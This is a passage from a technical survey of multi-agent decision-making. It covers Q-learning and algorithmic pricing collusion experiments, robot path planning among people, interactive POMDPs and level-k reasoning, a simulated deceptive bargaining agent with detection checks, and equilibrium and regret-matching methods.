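Here r is the reward the learner has just received, and the learning rate α controls how much the new experience changes the old estimate. The learner must also try actions that look inferior, usually by choosing at random with some probability, which the designer may reduce over time. In a fixed MDP, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under suitable conditions.

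*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) explains why this guarantee does not carry over to repeated games. Rivals change their behaviour as they experiment and learn, so the rewards and transitions that a learner faces keep changing, which computer scientists call non-stationarity. Each entry in the learner's table then mixes rewards earned while the same rival was behaving in different ways. In principle, the learner could restore a fixed environment by adding the rival's memory to its own state. But if the rival is also a Q-learner, that memory includes its entire table, which the learner can't see.

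A learner also influences what its rivals learn. Shoham observes that when several agents learn at the same time, learning cannot be separated from teaching. A Q-learner's table does not represent this influence, so the Q-learner chooses actions without accounting for what they teach its rivals.

Random experimentation makes cooperation especially hard to learn. Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that a rival that sets prices at random does not punish price cuts, so the best response to it can't be a collusive strategy. The learners can discover a collusive strategy only once they mostly use what they have learned, and by then they are experimenting much less.

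### Do pricing algorithms learn to collude?

The best-known experiments with independent learners concern pricing. Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms that repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each firm used its own Q-learner, whose state was both firms' last prices. With 15 possible prices, each learner had 225 states and 3,375 table entries. The learners had no prior knowledge of the market and could not communicate.

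Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. The learners typically ended up charging substantially more than the equilibrium price of the one-period game, though somewhat less than a monopolist would. They still overcharged substantially when there were three or four firms.

High prices alone do not prove collusion. Calvano and his co-authors reserve the term for prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, so that no firm gains by undercutting. They cite a study by Waltman and Kaymak in which learners with no memory and no concern for the future, which could not have been punishing anyone, restricted output even more than far-sighted ones. A firm may also overcharge by mistake if its model leaves out its competitors, because it then tends to underestimate how strongly its customers react to price.

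Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment by forcing one learner to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. The researchers concluded that the learners had discovered a punishment scheme by trial and error.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that conclusion. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in almost the same market, switched learning off, and examined the finished policies. On average, prices were 67% of the way from the one-period equilibrium to the monopoly price. A forced price cut had the effect Calvano and colleagues described and was unprofitable in 946 pairs.

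When learning is switched off, each learner's partner has a fixed policy, so the learner faces an ordinary MDP with 225 states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved this MDP for each of the 2,048 learners. On average, the best response earned 17.5% more than the learner's own policy. Only 124 learners were playing a best response, and only one pair had both learners doing so.

In a similar case in the prisoner's dilemma, a brief deviation reduces a player's total payoff but a longer one increases it. The opponent responds to a defection by defecting once, then cooperates again whatever the player did in the meantime. At γ = 0.9, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperating earns 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. A player who defects in every round receives 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, for a discounted total of about 31.1.

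Further tests cast doubt on whether the learners were punishing anything. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a learner to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival's price fell below its earlier level in 960 pairs, much as it did after a price cut. In 914 pairs, the two policies led to the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 states, so prices would have returned to that price or cycle after any disturbance.

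Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a real punishment scheme may respond to price rises too, so they also tested the learners against an opponent that began by cooperating but would punish any undercutting forever. Within four periods, 77% of the learners had undercut it, and they never returned to cooperation. A table with the same 225 states can hold hand-written policies that do punish, so its size wasn't the obstacle.

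The high prices also depended on which partner a learner faced. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched learners from different pairs, prices fell to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. This drop alone does not rule out equilibrium play, because players who have settled on different equilibria can also fail to coordinate. Calvano and colleagues had tried new pairings in which the learners kept learning. The learners' profit gain, measured on a scale from 0% at the one-period equilibrium to 100% at monopoly, fell from 85% to about 20% and then partly recovered.

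Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the high prices to the decline in experimentation. As the learners experiment less, they visit only a small part of their tables, and many of the other entries still hold their initial values or reflect only a few samples. The learners never try the deviations that would be profitable. The agent with the fixed-probability model of tit-for-tat also never tests its belief, but in its case this prevents cooperation instead of keeping prices high.

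If this explanation is right, prices should fall when the same amount of experimentation has to cover a larger table. With 200 possible prices instead of 15, they did fall, to only 23% of the way to the monopoly level. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had already found that when firms take turns, learners reach collusive equilibria with few possible prices but increasingly settle into cycles of high prices with more.

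The 17.5% figure depends on the competitor knowing its partner's complete policy, which it needs to find the most profitable deviation, and on the partner no longer learning. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their policies stabilised, as in the original experiment, the average gain was 10.4%. Q-learning also does not always produce the same kind of high prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which it leads to high prices without any punishment, and others under which it leads to punishment like that of the grim strategy.

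Q-learning can find collusive equilibria, but Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) conclude in *Artificial Collusion* that it does so too slowly to matter for the firm's objective. The original learners need about a million periods, which is 114 years if prices change every hour.

Frick tested soft actor-critic, a faster method that uses neural networks, so each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices. In 100 simulations of about 50,000 periods each, or nearly six years of hourly prices, average profits rose about 30% of the way from the one-period equilibrium level to the monopoly level. A one-period deviation was unprofitable in 36% of tests.

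That is weak evidence of punishment, because the share was already 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. A firm near its best response has little to gain from deviating, whether or not its rival would punish it. Frick also reports that another method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 periods by charging high prices unconditionally.

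An observer who modelled Q-learning firms as playing a collusive equilibrium would therefore correctly predict the high prices and, usually, the result of a brief price cut. But they would wrongly conclude that neither firm could gain by changing its policy. This would matter to a regulator because breaking up or rotating the pairings might lower prices for a while even if there were no threats to detect.

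### Cars and robots among people

A robot or self-driving car can also treat the people around it as part of the environment. A predict-then-plan system forecasts their paths, then chooses its own path around them. If the forecasts don't depend on the system's actions, they leave out its influence on those people, just as the fixed-probability model does in the prisoner's dilemma.

This can stop a robot from moving at all, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Suppose a robot must cross a busy hall and moves only if its path has at least a 90% chance of staying clear. It estimates that each of ten people nearby has an independent 10% chance of blocking the path. The chance of a clear path is then 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the robot waits. If people step aside for a moving robot, each person's chance of blocking the path might be only 1%, and the chance of a clear path would be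 just over 90%. Better forecasts of how people walk past a stationary robot would not solve the problem.

The planner can keep the single-agent model and make its forecasts of people's behavior depend on the robot's intended path. This corresponds to adding the agent's last move to the model in the prisoner's dilemma. These forecasts require data on how people respond to a moving robot, which a robot that always waits does not collect.

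Joint game-theoretic planning instead gives every agent a goal and looks for paths that are best responses to one another. One common procedure, iterated best response, starts with a guess about every agent's path. It improves one agent's path while holding the others fixed, does the same for the next agent, and repeats until no path changes. Each step is a single-agent problem of the kind described above, but the planner also recomputes the other agents' paths.

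In *Decision-Making Among Bounded Rational Agents* (Xu, Pushp and colleagues, 2022), the agents have only limited computation for each best response. Every agent has a default distribution q over sequences of actions, and it shifts probability towards sequences with a higher utility U:

π(a) ∝ q(a) e^(βU(a))

An agent with β = 0 follows its default. As β increases, the agent gets closer to an exact best response, but it has to evaluate more possible sequences.

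Xu and colleagues tested this in simulations where six or eight drones had to swap places with the drones opposite them without colliding. They varied one drone's β from 0.01 to 0.13 and kept the others at 0.05. With six drones, that drone detoured above the others when its β was 0.01. When its β was 0.13, it flew almost straight and made the others move aside.

The straight path worked because all the drones used the same planning method and had access to each other's β. A car's planner cannot rely on either condition on a public road. If it predicts that a driver looking at a phone will give way, it may cause a collision that a more cautious predict-then-plan system would have avoided. The drone simulations varied β within a single planning method, so they do not show whether that method would do better than predict-then-plan in traffic. That depends partly on whether the people nearby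 have noticed the vehicle and what they expect it to do, which the planner can only infer from their behaviour.

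## Modelling other agents as planners with beliefs

A driver who has seen a car pulling out will brake, but one who is looking at a phone will not. A planner that predicts both drivers with one fixed rule has to average the two cases. If it models what the driver has seen, it can change its forecast as soon as the driver starts to slow down. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) presents a general way to do this, called the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), which extends the POMDP by adding a model of the other agent to each hidden state of the world.

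An agent can model another agent as a simple rule, such as tit-for-tat or a fixed probability for each action. It can also model the other agent as a planner with its own beliefs, rewards, actions and senses that chooses actions to maximise its expected utility. That planner may have beliefs about the first agent, including what the first agent believes.

An I-POMDP is a decision-theoretic model, even though it can include the other agent's payoffs. Gmytrasiewicz (2002) explains in *On Decision-Theoretic Approach to Game Theory* that, in the decision-theoretic approach, the agent first predicts what the others will do and then solves only its own problem.

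### Updating a belief about a belief

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate their model with the tiger game, which Kaelbling and her co-authors had used for a single player. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. A player gains 10 points for opening the prize door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 for listening. A player who listens hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time.

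In the two-player version, each player has these payoffs for its own actions. If either player opens a door, the tiger's position is drawn again at random, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. A player who listens also hears a creak on the left, a creak on the right, or silence, which is a noisy signal of which door, if any, the other player opened. The correct signal comes 90% of the time, and each of the two wrong ones comes 5% of the time.

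Suppose player 1 has no idea where the tiger is and knows that player 2 has no idea either. Player 1 works out that player 2 will listen, and listens too. It hears a growl on the left and no creak. Player 2 has heard a growl of its own, which player 1 could not hear, so player 1 has to consider four cases:

| Tiger | Player 2's probability that the tiger is on the left | Player 1's probability for this case before its growl | After its growl |
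|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Player 1 now thinks there is a 0.85 probability that the tiger is on the left, and a 0.745 probability that player 2 also considers the left more likely.

For any two-player problem, with s for the state of the world and m for the model of player 2, the update is

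b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) Σ Pr(a₂ | m) T(s, a₁, a₂, s′) O₁(s′, a₁, a₂, o₁) Σ O₂(s′, a₁, a₂, o₂) τ(m, a₂, o₂, m′)

The first sum runs over s and m, the second over player 2's actions a₂, and the third over player 2's observations o₂. The sign ∝ means that player 1 finally rescales the results so that they add to 1. The terms are:

- b(s, m), player 1's earlier probability that the world was in state s and that m described player 2;
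- Pr(a₂ | m), the probability that such a player takes action a₂, which player 1 can find only by solving player 2's decision problem if m is a planner;
- T, the probability that the two actions together turn s into s′;
- O₁, the probability of what player 1 has just observed;
- O₂, the probability that player 2 observed o₂;
- τ, which is 1 if a player with the beliefs in m would have the beliefs in m′ after doing a₂ and observing o₂, and 0 if not.

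In the first row of the table, 0.425 is the initial 0.5 multiplied by player 2's 0.85 chance of hearing the growl on the left. Multiplying this by O₁, which is also 0.85, and rescaling gives 0.7225.

The formula assumes that neither player can see the other's model directly, and that neither can change it except by doing something the other observes.

### Where the nesting stops

If player 1 models player 2's beliefs about player 1's beliefs, and so on without end, no computer can carry out the belief update exactly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore limit the nesting to a finite depth. A level-0 planner has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 planner has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent. A level-2 planner can also have beliefs about level-1 models, and so on.

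The solution starts at level 0, where solving the POMDPs gives probabilities for the planners' actions. Those probabilities turn the level-1 problem into a POMDP too, and solving it gives the forecasts needed at level 2. If the agent considers M models at each level, a level-l planner has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models, this is roughly ten POMDPs at level 1 and a thousand at level 3, and each is PSPACE-hard even when the horizon is finite.

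Nested modelling gives the agent a definite recommendation, whereas equilibrium analysis may leave several. In an example from Gmytrasiewicz, two robots can each go to one of two observation points, and the first robot is unsure whether the second can see the point behind some trees. The game has two equilibria, one for each way of dividing the points between the robots. Under the nested model, the first robot should go to the point behind the trees, because the second is unlikely to go there.

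The nesting in this example ends in "no-information" models, which give every action the same probability. Ending it with a different assumption might change the answer, so the designer of a nested model has to choose that assumption instead of choosing an equilibrium.

### What a second growl is worth

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's tables for the tiger game let us calculate the value of a model of the other player in one simple case. A player starts with no idea where the tiger is, listens twice, and hears a growl on the left both times. It has one action left and can either open the right-hand door or listen again for a reward of −1.

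| Assumption about the other player | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected payoff from opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| There is no other player | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| Opens each door with probability 0.1; creaks ignored | 0.953 | 4.8 |
| The same, with silence at the second growl | 0.969 | 6.6 |
| The same, with a creak at the second growl | 0.896 | −1.4 |

The noise matters because the other player may have moved the tiger between the two growls. After the first growl the probability is 0.85, but a 20% chance that the tiger's position was redrawn at random lowers it to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78 before the second growl raises it again. The final probabilities in the first two rows differ by less than two percentage points, but the penalty for opening the wrong door is so large that the payoff drops by almost 2.

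The player recovers most of this loss on hearing silence. It hears silence 90% of the time if the other player only listened and 5% of the time if the other player opened a door, so silence raises the probability that the other player only listened from 80% to nearly 99%.

A player who opens the door after silence and listens after a creak gets about 4.9 on average, only 0.1 more than a player who ignores creaks. The gain is smaller than the difference between 4.8 and 6.6 because the 6.6 applies only when the second growl comes with silence, which happens about 78% of the time, while the 4.8 averages over silent and creaking cases. Creaks would help more with more steps left, since a player who hears one could start again and open a door after two new growls.

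None of these four rows requires modelling the other player as a planner, either, because a single-agent POMDP with creaks among its observations would produce all of them. Modelling the other player as a planner gives a better forecast of its next action. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi consider a player that begins with no information about the other's beliefs, hears one growl on the left and no creak, and has two steps left. It calculates that the other will listen again with probability 0.966. Using 0.966 instead of 0.8, opening the door after the second growl is worth about 6.4 on average, before the player accounts for the second creak or silence.

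So nearly all of the improvement over the noise model in this case comes from predicting player 2's patience. The prediction is good partly because Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that player 1 knows player 2's payoffs, hearing and horizon, and is uncertain only about where player 2 thinks the tiger is.

### Two thirds of the average

Behavioural economists use a similar but simpler hierarchy, mostly for games that people play once. In a level-k model, a level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

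The usual illustration is a game in which many people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is 50. A level-1 player therefore chooses 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15. A level-10 player chooses a number below 1. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, since at any higher average somebody would do better by choosing a lower number.

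Choosing 0 is a poor choice unless the other players have reasoned as far. If the average is 30, the winning number is 20, and the level-2 player beats both the level-10 and equilibrium players. A level-k player makes a related mistake by assuming that everyone else is exactly one level below.

Cognitive hierarchy models relax that assumption by letting each player believe that the others are spread over all the lower levels. For example, a level-2 player might think that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. It expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and chooses 27 instead of 22. An agent in a finitely nested I-POMDP can likewise put probabilities on models from every lower level. It also revises those probabilities as the game goes on, unlike players in the basic level-k and cognitive hierarchy models.

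The predictions for every higher level depend on what the modeller assumes about level 0. If level-0 players average 80 instead of 50, level-1 players choose 53 and level-2 players choose 36. A choice of 35 would then suggest a level-2 player, whereas with an average of 50 it would suggest a level-1 player. In this game, the starting point matters less at higher levels because all the choices shrink towards 0.

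In rock-paper-scissors, if level 0 plays rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock again. Changing level 0's move from rock to paper changes the move at every higher level, so a player gains nothing from reasoning further unless it also knows which level-0 move the opponent's reasoning starts from.

### Networks of influence diagrams

A program can try to learn both the starting point and the level from the opponent's moves. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) provides a compact notation for this. An influence diagram is a graph whose nodes are chance events, decisions and payoffs, and whose arrows show what depends on what. In a network of influence diagrams, each diagram (or "block") is one mental model of the game. A special node gives the probability that another agent uses a particular block to make its decision, and that block can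 refer to other blocks.

For rock-paper-scissors, Gal and Pfeffer start with a predictor that uses the history of play to predict Alice's next move. Suppose it predicts rock. In the simplest model of Alice, she plays rock. In the second, she expects Bob to anticipate rock and play paper, so she plays scissors. In the third, she expects Bob to anticipate scissors and play rock, so she plays paper. Another round of this reasoning would bring her back to rock, so three models are enough. Bob's program estimates how likely each model is from Alice's moves, updates the estimates during the match, and plays a best response to the mixture of models.

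The program played ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each of the top ten entrants in a programming competition and won every match. It did best against programs that searched for fixed patterns in its play and did not account for the possibility that it was modelling them.

Two conditions of the test made the task easier. Gal and Pfeffer stopped the competition's winner, Iocaine Powder, from switching to the equilibrium strategy when losing, as it normally does, because the switch would have hidden the reasoning they wanted their program to detect. They also limited the other programs to the last 100 rounds of history, though their own used only four. No opponent model can gain anything on average against a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability, so the result shows the value of modelling opponents whose moves follow a pattern.

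A network of influence diagrams saves space by describing separate uncertainties separately. Economists usually represent private beliefs and preferences in a Bayesian game, which combines everything an agent privately knows into a single "type". Each type then needs a probability for every combination of the other agents' types. With ten other agents and two types each, that is 1,024 combinations. If the types are independent, the network needs only ten probabilities. Gal and Pfeffer prove that any Bayesian game has an equivalent network whose size is at most proportional to the game's, but that converting a network into a Bayesian game can make the description exponentially larger.

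Blocks can also refer to each other in a circle, so that Alice models Bob as modelling Alice in the same way. There is then no need to choose a level 0, but a program no longer has an order in which to solve the blocks. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of the combined diagram, so the agent again has to compute an equilibrium, and there may be several. The paper's solution method picks one arbitrarily.

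### An opponent one level higher

An agent with finitely nested models can represent opponents only up to the level below its own. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that such an agent may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. Adding a level only raises this limit by one, because an agent that could model every opponent would have to model opponents that contain a complete model of itself.

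*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) shows in simulation how an opponent can exploit this. In its version of the ultimatum game, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. They play twelve rounds.

The simplest senders have no model of the receiver. Some make random offers, while others start close to zero and offer more after a refusal, up to a limit. The receiver is one level higher and tries to work out which type of sender it faces. It refuses low offers from a sender that will raise them, but accepts every offer from a random sender because refusing cannot improve the next one.

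A sender one level above the receiver can simulate the receiver's reasoning. It begins with a fairly high offer, which the bargaining senders would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then drops its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. A random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers with probability 1/11, so it is as likely to produce a run of very low offers as any other sequence of the same length. Bayes' rule therefore gives the receiver no reason to stop believing that the sender is random. On average, the deceptive senders kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on their minimum demands.

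The receiver can't represent the trick, but it could notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues add two checks. One tests whether the offers look typical of any sender the receiver can model. For some models it does this by compressing the sequence of offers with an ordinary file compressor, because a monotonous sequence shrinks more than a random one should. The other check compares the receiver's total reward with the totals it would expect from each kind of sender. If no kind passes both checks, the receiver refuses every offer from then on.

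The sender in these simulations knew about the checks and adapted by varying its offers and letting the receiver earn a plausible amount, which narrowed the gap between their incomes. The more demanding of the two deceptive senders took part only when the checks were lenient. But strict checks also raised false alarms against senders that were random, and the receiver then lost income by refusing good offers. The remedy also deters only senders that know about the threat. A sender that did not know could still trigger it, and both players would then earn nothing for the rest of the game.

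### The cost of each level, and recent shortcuts

A designer might respond to such an opponent by giving the agent another level, but each level takes a lot of computation. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) measured this in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, using a method that replaces exact beliefs with random samples, called particles. Each particle combines one possible state of the world with one possible model of the other agent. The program moves every particle forward one step, gives more weight to those that fit the latest observation, and draws a new set according to the weights. At level 2, every particle contains a planner whose own beliefs are another set of particles.

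With 1,000 particles at each level, one belief update in the tiger game took a third of a second at level 1 and 11 minutes 41 seconds at level 2, more than 2,000 times as long. The times themselves are out of date because the computer was a Pentium IV. The number of models the program must solve can grow as (KN)^l, where K is the number of other agents, N the number of particles and l the level. Sampling reduces the number of models at each level, but the number still grows exponentially with the level.

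Errors also become harder to bound at higher levels. For level 1, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz prove an upper bound on the loss from approximation. In the tiger game, with 1,000 particles and a horizon of three steps, this bound is 77.6, while the largest loss they observed was 2.8. They found no useful bound for higher levels, because a slight error in estimating the other agent's belief can completely change its predicted action.

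Other methods reduce how many possible futures the planner considers. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) adapts one such search method to I-POMDPs. The search samples possible courses of events and builds only a small part of the tree of future histories. The deceptive sender in the ultimatum game used this method to plan through to the last round.

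Some recent work focuses on inferring what another agent believes and wants. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a POMDP model of the agent to infer which beliefs and goals best explain its actions. To keep the belief representation compact, it stores a separate set of probabilities for each object's location. Five objects with ten possible places each then need 50 probabilities instead of 100,000, but this representation cannot capture a belief such as "the keys are wherever the bag is".

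*AutoToM* (2025) automatically chooses what to include in the model, adding goals, beliefs, observations or nested beliefs when a question requires them. On one test it scored 88.7 for questions about beliefs and 62.3 for questions about goals, compared with 55.7 and 32.3 for the language model GPT-4o. These scores measure how well a system explains behaviour, but an agent must also plan its own actions. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) combines the two tasks in one search tree for cooperating agents. At each step the planner predicts the other agent's action from its presumed beliefs, then uses that prediction as evidence about the world, since the other agent may have seen something the planner has not.

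Language models might supply models of other people without anyone having to build them by hand. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports some attempts to add explicit recursion to language models, but describes this as still difficult because the internal workings of language models are opaque.

A more radical way to reduce computation is to give up nesting. One contribution to *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) represents all the agents' beliefs as a single point in a low-dimensional space and tracks the point as it moves. This avoids the exponential growth in computation that comes with extra levels, and it suits problems in which many agents have to coordinate. However, it covers only first-order beliefs, so it does not explicitly represent the deceptive sender's belief about what the receiver believed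 about it, which the sender exploited.

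## Solving for an equilibrium

A player who relies on a forecast of its opponent can lose badly when the forecast is wrong, as the receiver in the ultimatum game did. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can instead choose the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff, which requires no forecast.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

Suppose a smuggler takes either the coast road or the mountain road each night, and a guard can watch only one of them. The table gives the smuggler's payoff, which is also the guard's loss.

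| | Guard watches the coast | Guard watches the mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggler takes the coast | 0 | 2 |
| Smuggler takes the mountains | 1 | 0 |

If the guard watches the coast with probability q, the smuggler averages 2(1 − q) on the coast road and q on the mountain road. At q = 2/3 both roads average 2/3, so the guard loses 2/3 a night on average whatever the smuggler does. At any other q, one of the roads averages more than 2/3. The smuggler can also guarantee an average of 2/3 by taking the coast road with probability 1/3. These two strategies form the game's equilibrium, and 2/3 is its value. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value. If a game has several equilibria, a player's strategy from any of them gives the same guarantee.

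Most policies that agents actually compute fall short of an equilibrium, and exploitability measures by how much. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for a pair of policies π₁ and π₂ as

expl(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ]

where J is player 1's expected payoff, the maximum runs over all policies π₁′ for player 1, and the minimum runs over all policies π₂′ for player 2. This is what a worst-case opponent earns on average if it plays each role half of the time. Suppose the guard and the smuggler both choose by tossing a coin. A smuggler who knows this takes the coast every night and earns 1. A guard who knows it watches the coast and holds the smuggler to 1/2. The exploitability is therefore (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4. At the equilibrium it is zero. Rudolph and colleagues add that in complex games,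 even policies with a low positive exploitability tend to win reliably in practice.

The equilibrium strategy limits the guard's losses but doesn't take advantage of a predictable smuggler. If the smuggler always takes the mountain road, a guard using this strategy still loses 2/3 a night, while a guard who noticed the habit would lose nothing.

### Where the guarantee fails

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent can hurt the player only by earning more itself. At an equilibrium, the opponent can't earn more by changing its strategy, so a player who keeps to the equilibrium is protected. This protection isn't guaranteed in games where the opponent can hurt both players at once. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2004) uses the standard example of two people who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

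| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

There are three equilibria: both players choose Bach, both choose Stravinsky, or each chooses its own favourite with probability 2/3. In the third, they meet with probability only 4/9, and each earns 2/3 on average. The row player's strategy in this equilibrium does not guarantee that amount, because a column player who always chooses Stravinsky reduces it to 1/3. The row player could guarantee 2/3 by choosing Bach with probability 1/3, but that strategy is not part of any equilibrium.

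With three players, someone who follows one equilibrium can lose if the others follow a different one, even if the payoffs always add to zero. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three toss fair coins, they are in equilibrium and average zero. Everyone showing heads is also an equilibrium. If two of them always show heads while the third tosses a coin, the third pays 2 half of the time and loses an average of 1 per round, even if the other two did not conspire.

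Players in such games have to settle on the same equilibrium, which game theorists call the problem of equilibrium selection. If the row player follows the Bach equilibrium and the column player follows the Stravinsky one, both earn nothing, although each has played an equilibrium strategy. An equilibrium that is better for everyone may also be riskier. Suppose two hunters each earn 4 if they hunt a stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone earns nothing. A hunter who goes after a hare earns 3 whatever the other does. Hunting the stag together is the better equilibrium, but going after the stag makes sense only for a hunter who is at least 75% sure the other will do the same. Players can solve the selection problem through conventions, conversation or shared experience, which the payoff table leaves out.

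When players have private information, they may also have to agree on probabilities. The usual equilibrium concept for these games assumes that they all start with the same ones. Suppose one player can threaten another. The target would lose 1 by giving in and 5 if the threat were carried out, so it gives in if it thinks the probability that the threat is binding is above 0.2. If the first player can bind itself to the threat and believes the target's estimate is 0.3, it will do so. But if the target's estimate is 0.1, the target refuses and the threat is carried out, which hurts both players and which neither wanted. If they had shared the estimate of 0.1, the first player would have foreseen the refusal and made no threat.

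### Is an equilibrium good advice?

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, reject equilibrium as advice for a single player. They argue that a player should assign its own probabilities to what the others will do and choose the action with the highest expected utility. This calculation works the same way with two players or ten, and whether or not their payoffs add to zero, so many of game theory's standard distinctions matter little. But the distinction between a single game and a repeated one becomes more important, because earlier rounds are evidence about later ones.

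Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this throws away information, because if the players are rational and expect each other to be rational, their probabilities should reflect that. He added that even when players expect less than complete rationality, game theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

How useful Harsanyi's information is depends on the game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the opponent is rational is enough to predict that it will defect. In the concert game, it isn't enough to predict which concert the opponent will choose. The row player may expect the column player to choose Bach, while the column player expects the row player to choose Stravinsky. If each chooses the best response to its own belief, they go to different concerts, even if each is certain that the other is rational. Expecting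 rationality rules out some beliefs, but it often leaves several that lead to different actions.

Kadane and Larkey's advice gives the guard in the smuggling game no reason to randomise. Under it, the guard should watch the coast every night if they think the smuggler takes the coast road with a probability above 1/3, and the mountains every night if they think the probability is lower. A smuggler who can work out what the guard believes gets through every time. The advice is sound if the guard's probabilities are right, but the guard has good reason to doubt them if the smuggler is studying the guard.

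The guard can also compromise. If it suspects that the smuggler now uses only the mountain road, it can watch the coast with probability 0.6 instead of 2/3. Its loss against such a smuggler then falls from 0.67 to 0.60, but its worst-case loss rises from 0.67 to 0.80. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how confident the guard is in its suspicion.

A later paper in the same debate, *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann*, calls the two approaches "virtually first cousins". They are related in that an equilibrium player also chooses a best response to a belief, namely that the others will play their parts in the equilibrium. The two approaches differ on where that belief should come from.

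### From best responses to regrets

Linear programming needs the whole payoff table, but poker and similar games have far too many strategies to list. Researchers therefore use methods that approach an equilibrium step by step, usually through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself.

The simplest method is to repeatedly compute a best response to the latest opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, this produces the same cycle as the levels of reasoning did, and there is always an opponent that can beat the current strategy every time. Rudolph and colleagues describe two older methods that avoid the cycle by keeping track of earlier strategies.

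In fictitious play, each player computes a best response to the average of the opponent's strategies so far. If both players start with rock, each plays paper in the second and third rounds. Paper is then common enough that scissors is as good a reply as paper, and by the fifth round both players have switched to scissors. Each new round changes the average less, so players repeat the same move for longer before switching, and the averages approach 1/3 for each move. In a game played over many turns, averaging means picking one of the earlier policies at random before the game starts and following it to the end.

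Double oracle starts with a small set of strategies, finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to that set, adds the best response to that equilibrium, and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if the set contains only rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper, and the best response is scissors. With all three moves, the equilibrium gives each a probability of 1/3, and no other strategy can improve on it. In a large game, the method may stop long before the set includes every strategy, though it can also need many additions.

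Both methods need a new best response at every iteration. If an agent has to learn that response by trial and error, it must solve an entire single-agent learning problem each time. Regret matching, which *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) credits to Hart and Mas-Colell, requires much less work. After each round, the player calculates how much more each action would have earned than the one it took. It adds up these regrets over all rounds, sets any negative totals to zero, and chooses each action in the next round with probability proportional to that action's total.

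Suppose a player chose rock and lost to paper, for a payoff of −1. Rock has a regret of 0 because it was the move played. Paper would have tied, for a regret of 1, and scissors would have won, for a regret of 2. The player's next mixture is in proportion to these regrets, with 0 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors. If the player then draws scissors and loses to rock, the regrets rise by 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. The totals are now 1, 3 and 2, so the next mixture is 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

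The connection between regret and equilibrium takes only a few lines to derive. Let u be player 1's average payoff over all rounds, and let π̄₁ and π̄₂ be the players' average strategies. Player 1's average regret is what the best fixed strategy would have earned minus what player 1 did earn:

r₁ = max J(π₁′, π̄₂) − u

Player 2 loses what player 1 earns, so its average regret is

r₂ = u − min J(π̄₁, π₂′)

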